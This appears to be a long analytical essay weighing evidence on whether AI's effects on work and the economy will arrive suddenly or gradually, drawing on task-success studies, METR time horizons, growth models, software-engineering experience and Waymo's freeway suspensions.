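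Demirer and colleagues conclude that smooth improvements in AI can have little effect until they reach a level at which the firm reorganises, and a much larger effect after that. Their example is a job with an easy step and a hard step that is as difficult for AI as eleven easy ones in a row. The firm uses no AI until AI's success rate on the easy step reaches 50%, and hands over only the easy step until the rate reaches about 92%. Above that, it hands over both steps as a chain. Human time falls from 14 units to 10.3 between the two switches, then to 4 as the success rate approaches 100%.

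How sudden this looks depends on the scale. If success on the easy step follows the logistic curve, rising from 50% to 92% takes as much extra ability as rising from 92% to 99.2%. The first rise saves 3.7 units of time and the second saves 6.0. The same gain in ability therefore saves about 60% more time after the reorganisation, a much less dramatic change than it appears from the percentages.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI could speed up with records of which tasks people do with Claude. They took the order of 13,482 steps, in 525 groups of business processes, from a catalogue written by practitioners, and had GPT-5-mini order the tasks in more than 850 American occupations. In both sets, the steps that people do with AI are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step in a process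 where it does the neighbouring steps, and it is used less in processes where the steps suited to it are scattered.

This is good evidence that the arrangement of work affects where people use AI, but weaker evidence that the effort of checking AI's work is the reason. Neighbouring steps often use the same documents and software, which would also make people hand them over together. The match between the catalogue and the usage records is limited, with only 4% of the catalogue's steps counted as AI's work. The data also cover a single point in time, so they cannot show a firm reorganising suddenly as AI passes some level of quality.

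*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford, makes a similar prediction for a different reason. People get better at a task partly by doing related ones, so a worker may keep doing tasks that a machine could do because the practice helps with the tasks it can't. Automating the first few of these related tasks then adds little or no output, and automating the rest adds more.

### How long independent barriers take to fall

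In all of these models, steady progress produces a sudden effect, but none of them implies that the barriers themselves fall close together. There are also reasons to think that they fall separately. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces AI's uneven abilities to several causes. Labs can train models on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check a business strategy. Some work depends on knowledge that is hard to put into text, such as whom to call when a university's finance system rejects a form. Other work involves physical objects, or adversaries who try to trick the AI. Progress on one of these problems need not help with the others.

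Suppose that ten barriers stand between AI and some goal, that they are independent, and that each has a constant rate of falling of λ = 0.5 a year (λ is the Greek letter lambda). The chance that a given barrier still stands after t years is exp(−0.5t), and on average it lasts 1/λ, or two years. With m barriers left, any of them could be the next to fall, so the average wait for the next fall is 1/(mλ). Adding up the waits from ten barriers down to one gives

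average time until all have fallen = (1/λ) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) = 2 × 2.93 = 5.9 years

The fifth barrier falls after 1.3 years on average, so half are gone in less than a quarter of the total time. The last barrier takes another two years after the ninth. If the goal requires all ten, the effect is sudden, but the barriers fall quickly at first and then more and more slowly, which is the opposite of a clustered fall. The last few would take even longer if the barriers differed in difficulty, because the hardest would tend to be left at the end.

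This result would change if labs aimed at reverse salients. Suppose labs split a fixed amount of research effort equally among the remaining barriers, and doubling the effort on a barrier doubles the rate at which it falls. The total rate then stays at five barriers a year, however many remain.

| Barriers left | Average wait for the next fall if the effort on each barrier stays fixed (years) | Average wait if effort shifts to the barriers that are left (years) |
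|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Total, from ten to none | 5.9 | 2.0 |

Shifting effort to the remaining barriers removes the long waits at the end, but the barriers then fall at even intervals, no shorter than the first ones. Even this is optimistic, because ten times as many researchers rarely solve a problem ten times as fast. If doubling the effort raises the rate by only 41%, the total time is about 3.2 years and the waits still lengthen towards the end.

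Barriers can fall close together by chance. With three barriers left and fixed effort on each, all three take 3.7 years to fall on average, but there is a 6% chance that they all fall within one year. Such a cluster is likely only if the barriers depend on each other in some way that does not come from shifting effort among them.

Research feedback would be one such dependence, if each fallen barrier helped AI work on the others. The waits keep shrinking only if every fall multiplies the rates of the remaining barriers by more than m/(m − 1), where m is the number standing before the fall. An increase of just over 11% is enough when ten barriers become nine, but the last barrier's rate has to more than double when two become one.

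A shared cause, such as a new training method, doesn't have to meet that condition. It could remove several barriers in the same month, even if earlier ones fell slowly.

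## The view that ability rises broadly and evenly

Chess, tractors and coding agents are single cases, and someone looking for sudden change could have picked them because they show it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) tested AI on thousands of ordinary work tasks. It found little sign of sudden jumps and concluded that AI is improving gradually at most written work at the same time.

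The title refers to two possible graphs of AI's success rate on tasks against how long the tasks take a person, with time on a logarithmic scale. In the "crashing waves" graph, AI nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails above it. A slightly better model raises that length, so people whose tasks were just beyond it see AI go from useless to reliable in a short time. In the "rising tides" graph, the success rate declines gradually with length, and a better model raises it a little for tasks of every length.

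### How the study worked

Mertens and colleagues, most of whom work at MIT FutureTech, started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 of the catalogue's 18,786 tasks on which AI might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote specific assignments of about 150 words that included all the necessary information. For each assignment, five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 each wrote an answer of at most 700 words.

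The judges had at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that the assignment was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated the five answers without knowing that AI had written them. On the 9-point scale, a 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as success. They replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, mostly because of careless or contradictory responses, and ended up with 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

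### What the workers found

Judges rated 60% of the answers usable without edits, and rated 27% of them better than an average worker's. The best models of mid-2024 succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and the best models of late 2025 succeeded on more than 70%. But even the late-2025 models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person less than about five minutes.

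The study measures changes in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. Log-odds are 0 at 50% success, 1.4 at 80% and 2.2 at 90%. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length. On the fitted curve, AI succeeds at 68% of ten-minute tasks and 55% of tasks a hundred times as long.

When Mertens and colleagues compared models from 2025 with older ones, the curve had moved up by nearly the same amount at every task length, with slopes of −0.28 and −0.27. Larger models, however, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. The parallel shift alone is not evidence for a tide, because in a crashing wave the curve also shifts in parallel but is steeper. METR (2026) reports in a research note that, for the software tests behind its time horizons, predictions were most accurate when every model had the same slope. In both sets of data,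 therefore, the curve moves without changing shape, but its steepness differs between them.

The slope varied among the 22 families of jobs. It was steepest in personal care, at −0.39, and in half the families it was indistinguishable from zero. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope is steeper where longer tasks contain more steps that depend on each other. Success rates ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the figure covers only the written part of the job.

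For the best models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year. Mertens and colleagues project that if this continues, AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most tasks in the study by 2030, depending on task length. The forecast has been fairly stable. An earlier version of the study, described in Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work*, had only about 17,000 ratings and projected 80% to 95% by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). One more year at 0.41 would raise that to 86% to 97%.

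### How flat the curve is

A fall from 90% success to 10% is a drop of 4.4 in log-odds. Log-odds fall by 0.27 with each tenfold increase in task length, so the drop takes about 16 such increases, and the longer task would have to be ten million billion times as long as the shorter one. Taken literally, the fitted curve reaches 90% at tasks of a few thousandths of a second and 10% at tasks of more than a million years, and no such tasks exist. Task length is a very weak predictor of whether AI will succeed at a task.

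METR's published time horizons imply a much steeper curve. Log-odds are 0 at the 50% horizon and ln(4), or 1.39, at the 80% horizon, so

fall in log-odds per tenfold step = 1.39 / log₁₀(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio between them is 10.7, which gives a slope of 1.35. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours and 70 minutes, give nearly the same slope. Mertens and colleagues also reanalysed the data from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and got a slope of 1.08.

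| Data | Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in length | Tenfold steps from 90% to 10% success |
|---|---|---|
| Work tasks, all models (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.27 | 16.3 |
| METR's original software tasks, all models | 1.08 | 4.1 |
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 3.3 |
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.37 | 3.2 |

How long AI takes to cross a threshold depends on the yearly gain in log-odds, a × g in the earlier formula. At the study's 0.41 a year, average success on tasks of a given length takes 10.7 years to rise from 10% to 90%. In version 1.1 of its measurements, METR (2026) reported that its horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. That is 0.84 orders of magnitude a year, which with Opus 4.5's slope adds 1.13 to the log-odds each year, so the same rise takes 3.9 years. Progress is more abrupt at METR's rate, but four years still gives people some time to prepare.

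In the worker study, the length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's tests, although success rates rose more slowly. When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement greatly increases the length of task that AI can do half the time. Mertens and colleagues warn that doubling times can mislead for this reason, and they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

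### Why the two sets of data disagree

Some of METR's tasks take a person only seconds, and AI almost always succeeds at them, which could steepen METR's curve. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99.

Mistakes in the workers' time estimates are harder to dismiss. If workers misjudge how long tasks take, some short tasks are counted as long ones and the curve looks flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues simulated such mistakes and concluded that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to make METR's slope as flat as theirs, which they considered implausible. But their simulation treated the reported times as correct and added errors to them, although those times already contained any errors the workers had made.

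A rough calculation that allows for this gives a much smaller figure. Random errors shrink a slope by the share of the variance in reported times (on the logarithmic scale) that they account for. A tenth of the reported times were half an hour or less, and a tenth were 25 hours or more. With that spread, a median error of a factor of about 2.4 would turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27. METR found that its own researchers' estimates of task length were usually within a factor of four of the truth, which corresponds to a median error of a factor of about two. If workers are about as accurate, their true slope is roughly 0.5. Errors could therefore explain a good part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

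Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, because METR's software and research problems have definite answers and most office work does not. But subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs in their own study was only 0.29. The form of the test probably matters as much. On METR's tasks, an AI has to carry out the work, and an automatic check can fail the whole result for one mistake, so the risk of failure compounds over a long job. In the worker study, even an assignment that would take a person several days supplied the facts and called for about a page of text, so the AI didn't have to do most of the work that makes such a job long.

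Evidence from real work with agents also suggests a steep curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that by October 2026 its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the typical task in the longer group takes twice as long, the slope is about 1.5. This figure is rough because the mix of work may differ between the groups, and success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

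Even in METR's data, task length predicts difficulty better for some tasks than for others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They also note that METR found only a weak link between length and success when it tried the method on video tasks. The flat curve in the worker study may therefore mean that length is a poor measure of difficulty for most office work, rather than that all such work is about equally difficult.

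### What an average can hide

Average success can rise smoothly even when AI's ability on single tasks changes suddenly. If a hundred workers each do one task, and every year AI goes from useless to perfect at ten of those tasks, average success rises ten percentage points a year, which is about what Mertens and colleagues observed. Yet for each worker, the change happens all at once. Their data can't rule this out. Each of the five models answered an assignment only once, so nobody knows whether a model with 60% success does 60% of assignments reliably or does all of them 60% of the time.

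METR ran its tasks repeatedly, and Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt. They would have expected about 60% if success depended only on the model and the length of the task. For software, at least, success on a single task is therefore closer to all or nothing than the average curve suggests. If office work is similar, the gradual rise in average success there could consist of thousands of small, abrupt gains on individual tasks at different times.

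### What the study leaves out

The selection of tasks limits what the study can show about barriers. The study used GPT-4 to keep only tasks where AI seemed likely to help, and even the models of mid-2024 had success rates between 44% and 67% across almost the whole range of task lengths. These rates are in the middle of the logistic curve, where progress looks like a straight line. A barrier that AI hardly ever overcomes would be at the bottom of the curve, and the study has few such cases.

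It also has no long agentic work, in which an AI opens files, uses software and responds to the results. Each assignment needed only one written reply, with no conversation and no outside information. METR's tasks do require an agent to act, but Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways they are easier than real work, including that they involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. METR adds, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than such benchmarks suggest.

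Although AI has improved at most written work, progress has been less even on work that requires judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a METR update, included more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even as the time horizons kept growing.

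The models in the study are also old, since its trend ends in August 2025. Mertens and colleagues regard their forecast as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. But between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46%. Measured in log-odds, that rise was more than four times as fast as the study's yearly rate. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but it is hard to be confident that the forecast is an upper bound.

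### From even gains to whole jobs

Suppose the study is right about single tasks, and a job consists of ten written tasks that must all succeed, with the outcome of each independent of the others. If the log-odds of success on each task rise by 0.41 a year, the chance of completing all ten takes nearly eight years to go from 10% to 90%. This is faster than the 10.7 years for a single task, but not sudden.

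A sudden effect is more likely to come from employers' decisions. An employer who will not hand over a task until AI succeeds 90% of the time gets no benefit as the success rate rises from 70% to 89%. At the study's pace, that rise takes about three years. The success rate is growing by less than four points a year when it reaches 90%. Thousands of employers with the same standard and similar models could still all switch within months of each other, but if their standards range from 85% to 95%, the switch is spread over almost three years.

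Broad improvement adds to this effect because different tasks reach the same standard at similar times. On the study's trend for the best models, average success reaches 90% on six-minute tasks around the start of 2028 and on five-day tasks about 2.3 years later. With METR's doubling time, that gap would be 3.7 years. When success falls only slightly as tasks get longer, progress at each length is slower, but tasks of different lengths reach a given success rate closer together. After years of small gains, an office that does many kinds of written work might therefore become able to hand over most of them within a couple of years.

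In an article from MIT Sloan, Mertens argues that many jobs include tasks that language models cannot do, so people and AI are more likely to divide the work than whole occupations are to disappear. How long such a job lasts then depends on the tasks the study left out.

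## The view that slow barriers keep setting the pace

On this view, the tasks AI cannot do matter more than the ones it can, because the hardest barriers fall slowly even if the others fall quickly. Supporters of this view accept that AI is improving fast. Steve Newman's late 2024 Second Thoughts post *AI is Racing Forward* compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which moves quickly but has a very long way to go.

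### Requirements nobody had listed

In his earlier post for Second Thoughts, from 2023, Newman argued that people cannot see the whole of some problems until they have solved parts of them. Early in computing, people assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, since the only known chess players had it. Then programmers wrote decent chess programs that searched through possible moves, which showed that chess does not require general intelligence.

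His second example is cancer. Researchers first needed drugs that attack cancer cells. They then found that a drug could help one patient and do nothing for another, because cancer is many diseases with uncontrolled cell growth in common. After that they had to spare healthy cells, reach the inside of solid tumours and stop tumours from mutating to evade the drugs. Newman wrote that a researcher from the 1970s would find today's treatments miraculous, yet cancer was still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

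The 2024 post also describes an imaginary robot athlete that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and seems about to win everything else. But it has never faced an opponent or worked with teammates, and it turns out to follow preprogrammed plans and cannot react. Newman thought AI's victories in 2023 also resembled one another. The exams and tests it had passed needed no background information, and a qualified person could have done each part in a few minutes without revising.

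A simple calculation shows how much this could matter to a forecast. Suppose people can see ten barriers and AI overcomes five a year. Counting down the list gives two years. If each fallen barrier uncovers 0.8 new ones on average, the list shrinks by only one a year, so it takes ten years to empty. In general,

total barriers = visible barriers / (1 − new barriers uncovered by each fall)

which is 50 in this case. If each fall uncovers 0.9 new barriers, the total is 100 and the work takes 20 years. If each uncovers one or more, the list never empties. AI overcomes five barriers a year in all of these cases, so a researcher who measured only the pace of progress could not tell them apart.

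Newman also warned readers to expect AI to solve particular tasks unexpectedly quickly. A task may need much less than people assume, as chess showed, and a new ability could also remove barriers that nobody had noticed. He thought it unlikely that all the necessary behaviours would come "for free" as labs built larger models, but he did not rule it out.

### Newman's argument in 2026

Newman's 2024 post listed tasks that AI could not do at the time, such as running a third-grade classroom, writing a tightly plotted novel, working out why a team was doing badly, planning a marketing campaign and swapping memories with an old friend. A commenter objected that several of these required access more than intelligence. An AI that could read a team's email and chat history might diagnose the team's problems quite well. AI looks much closer to planning a marketing campaign, at least, now that Claude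 Fable 5.2 has planned a company about as well as a team of Mollick's MBA students.

In 2023, Newman also expected language models to struggle with extended creative work that takes many rounds of revision, and he thought human-level AI was decades away. The mathematical proofs of 2026 required that kind of work, so a barrier he considered fundamental has fallen in at least one field. He was right that bigger models alone would not be enough. He noted in his 2024 post that o1, OpenAI's first model to sustain a long chain of reasoning, needed a new training approach. But he underestimated how quickly such approaches would produce results.

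His point about background information has held up better. The models that failed Epoch AI's test of office work did many parts of it competently, but GPT-6 Astra reported the effects of its own faulty setup as a discovery. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes several attempts to measure this weakness, including simulated vending machine businesses and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

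Newman's argument seems to apply better to office work than to mathematics. An office report can fail for reasons that nobody thought to write down, whereas a mathematical proof only has to pass a proof checker. Hidden barriers are therefore a good reason to expect slow progress on vaguely defined goals, but a poor reason to expect it on problems with an exact test of success.

### Why infinite software adds about 2%

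Economists have a more formal version of the slow view. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the whole economy as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people and machines do, and the tasks are equally important, output is

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

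The number σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is near zero, the economy works like a fixed recipe, in which extra flour is useless without extra eggs. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, which makes ρ about −2.3. Because ρ is negative, a task that machines do in infinite amounts adds zero to the sum in the brackets, while the remaining tasks keep the sum above zero and output finite. This model is a gentler version of the O-ring models, in which qualities multiply.

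If AI did some tasks in infinite amounts and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy's spending that now goes to those tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinite software would make the country about 2% richer, and with σ at 0.3, less than 1%. The table applies the formula to larger shares as well.

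| Tasks that AI does in infinite amounts | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work (one third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything but the last 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The example of computers makes the low figures easier to believe. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which one to invert.

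The figures in the middle row of the table are probably too low, because the formula holds the amount of every other task fixed. This hardly matters for software, but when AI takes over half of all paid work, it amounts to assuming that the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. That assumption is generous, since an accountant may not be good at an electrician's job, but some of the displaced workers would surely find other useful work.

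### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti's full model adds feedback. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds research that produces more ideas. They set the model's parameters from American history, which required knowing when machines took over each task. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for this information and call the result a "heroic measurement".

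On these figures, machines in private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If no tasks had passed to machines after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If it overstated that pace by a factor of two, the minimum gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

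When AI continues the historical pattern, simulated growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without any acceleration. In the faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In newer runs from Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, this scenario (labeled "Moore's Law Everywhere") reaches 13% growth by 2040. The fast scenario starts in 2020 with growth above 4%, about twice the US average over the past 150 years, so its dates are best read as illustrations.

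Even this model has a sudden ending. Jones and Tonetti explain the fast scenario with a simplified equation in which growth depends on the level already reached. It implies that

growth rate after t years = g / (1 − (Φ − 1) × g × t)

where g is the initial growth rate and Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the strength of the feedback. With their values of 4.2% and 2.06, growth takes about 11 years to double, less than six to double again and less than three to double a third time. It becomes infinite after about 23 years. Weak links stretch this to roughly 40 years in the full simulation, but they do not prevent it, because growth explodes once machines have taken over the last of them. In the historical scenario Φ is 0.95, just below the level at which growth can explode.

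Growth figures might not show in advance whether growth will explode or slow down. Jones and Tonetti ran the historical scenario once with machines eventually taking over every task and once with 3% of tasks reserved for people forever. Growth explodes in the first run and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second, but the two runs are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

Charles Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but hasten some of its harms. If every link is essential, an attacker has to break only one. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system long before it makes the economy grow faster.

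### How binding are the weak links?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past automation but doubts that it describes AI. In the model, each new idea improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever tasks are holding them back. In the earlier example, shifting effort in this way cut the time needed to clear ten independent barriers from 5.9 years to 2.0, so the omission could be large.

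Coey also questions treating the numbers from the past forty years as constants. AI may make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work, which would strengthen the feedback. Investment in AI could also create digital workers, whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. The model gives each task entirely to people or entirely to machines, but real workers often use AI to do the hard tasks better. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is vastly easier than building them, and doesn't estimate how much any of them would speed up growth.

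In a July 2026 post, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor estimated that growth would reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger argues that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once people no longer do the weak-link tasks, so the date when machines take over those tasks matters much more. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for at least several decades, people will keep helping dementia patients through confused nights, rewiring renovated buildings, running kindergarten classrooms and negotiating delicate deals. The blogger expects AI to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and expects the weak links after that to be things like energy.

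The point about elasticity is right. The last row of the table shows that even at σ = 0.3, automating 95% of the economy yields a 3.6-fold gain, while automating all of it yields an unlimited one. The date of 2030 has much less support. It requires general-purpose robots by about the end of the decade, a forecast the blogger bases partly on extending METR's time horizons from software to physical work. But task length predicted success poorly even on METR's video tasks, so there is little reason to expect one trend to cover both. The blogger does fairly object that Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that can learn many kinds of task had much effect on the economy.

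### The work between the tasks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that people will remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task anyone can describe. He made this argument in a note on his Substack, aisnakeoil, responding to a chart Anthropic published in September 2026 of how much of its own work AI was doing. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, he argued, they can hand it to AI. People still have to do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He therefore predicted that automating 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause any sudden change.

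His evidence comes from software engineering. He says that a year earlier, many people expected that once AI could write nearly all code, software output would explode, customers would build their own programs instead of buying them, and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies have since reached that point. They still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. Some teams also have new problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout.

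Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe software engineering as a sandwich of deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better AI alone will not be enough to automate the outer two. A slide in Narayanan's keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul showed the middle layer shrinking to a sliver while the outer layers grew (Fortune, 2026). Layoff data give some support to this view. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to disclose on their layoff notices whether AI was involved, and Willison (2026), discussing the essay, writes that the data still do not support the idea that AI is causing mass unemployment.

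This evidence weighs against the view that crossing a threshold makes AI suddenly useful. Coding agents crossed one in 2025 and dramatically changed how programmers work, but what the programmers' customers receive has changed much less. A sudden improvement at a task can evidently bring only a modest gain to the people the work is for.

How long the gain stays modest depends on how much human time the outer layers, deciding and delivering, still require. If building takes half of a team's time, making it instant at most doubles the team's output. If AI later takes over enough of the deciding and delivering that people spend only 10% of the original time, output can rise to ten times its original level, and cutting the remainder to 5% can double it again. Narayanan's prediction of no sudden change depends on the outer layers continuing to require much of the human time they take now.

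This view is hard to test. The rule that AI does only specifiable work can never fail if every job AI takes over is afterwards counted as specifiable. A fair test would name the in-between tasks in advance and check later whether AI had taken them over. Some of these tasks, such as noticing that a surprising result comes from a badly designed experiment, seem to be ones that AI just can't do well enough yet. Narayanan's research on AI agents found weaknesses in creativity and judgment, but he sets them aside in his note because AI companies might overcome them soon. His argument is strongest where the in-between work involves responsibility. A company may want a person to answer for a decision however good the AI's advice is, and Narayanan considers that desirable because it gives people many points at which to oversee the AI.

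### Driverless cars

People who hold this view often cite driverless cars, which have been close to success for a very long time. The roboticist Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2007, driverless cars completed the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the American military research agency DARPA, and the idea began to seem practical. Newman's 2023 post pointed out that people had long been too optimistic about when the cars would arrive. Sixteen years after the contest, he wrote, they were still not ready, despite having driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

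The best self-driving cars now drive well. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites figures from Waymo, the leading operator, that show its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Waymo's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and the company carries passengers in over a dozen American cities.

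Driving on freeways has gone less smoothly. Waymo began offering driverless rides on Californian freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It stopped in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, according to Kelety's Associated Press report, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere else. The company said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

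Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no remedy for it when The Straits Times reported the filing in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Federal investigators are also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

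None of these situations was a surprise. Newman's 2023 list of what makes driving difficult already included construction, detours and police directing traffic, and it mentioned a report that another company's driverless car had stopped in wet concrete. The case is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that some barriers fall slowly than for his claim that they stay hidden. Only the details were hidden, such as what to do when a truck or a pedestrian blocks the view of the officer.

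Engineers call rare situations like these a *long tail*. Suppose one kind comes up every 10,000 miles, another every 100,000, another every million, and so on. A fleet then has to drive about ten times as far to meet each new kind. If its mileage grows tenfold every four years, it meets a new kind about every four years, even if its engineers fix each one overnight. The barriers fall at a steady pace that depends on how fast the fleet's mileage grows rather than on how good the software is.

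The long tail also explains how Waymo can have an excellent safety record and still suspend its freeway rides. A situation that arises once in a million miles hardly affects the average crash rate, but a fleet that has driven 270 million miles has probably met it hundreds of times. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco as saying that the data still show driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, though the cars often fail to understand context.

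One remaining weakness can also do a lot of commercial damage. Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said that airport trips are a large part of what Waymo could earn and that losing freeways is a real problem for that business, although cars can still reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets. Waymo lost its freeway access within a week of the first November incident, so a sudden change can also be a setback.

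The pace of driverless cars is a poor guide to the pace of AI in general. A car cannot pause in the middle of a freeway while someone reviews its plan, but an agent that writes code can submit a draft, run tests and try again. Driverless cars are a much better guide for work where a rare mistake is serious and irreversible.

### The bear case, 20 months later

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in March, is a detailed sceptical forecast. Ruthenis expected language models to become useful tools in the economy but not to lead to human-level AI. Most of the forecast rested on the idea that a model can solve problems close to those in its training data but loses track on long tasks that go far beyond them. Enough time has passed to check several of the predictions.

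| Prediction in March 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Longer chains of reasoning probably won't solve mathematics | Wrong about the field's most famous problems |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading | Wrong in mathematics |
| Agents will stay poor at long, complex work | Wrong for software that is easy to check |
| Training by trial and error won't carry over from easily checked work to other work | Partly right |
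| AI will raise productivity mainly as a tool for people | Right so far in software |
| Human-level AI will need a different approach, probably found in the 2030s | Undecided |

The prediction about long tasks failed most clearly in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports fast progress on large programming jobs that a computer can check easily and that need few new ideas. Based on that progress, it predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some jobs of this kind that would take a person years or even decades. It also raises the estimated chance that AI will fully automate its own research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, which leaves a little over a 70% chance that the sceptics are right about that date.

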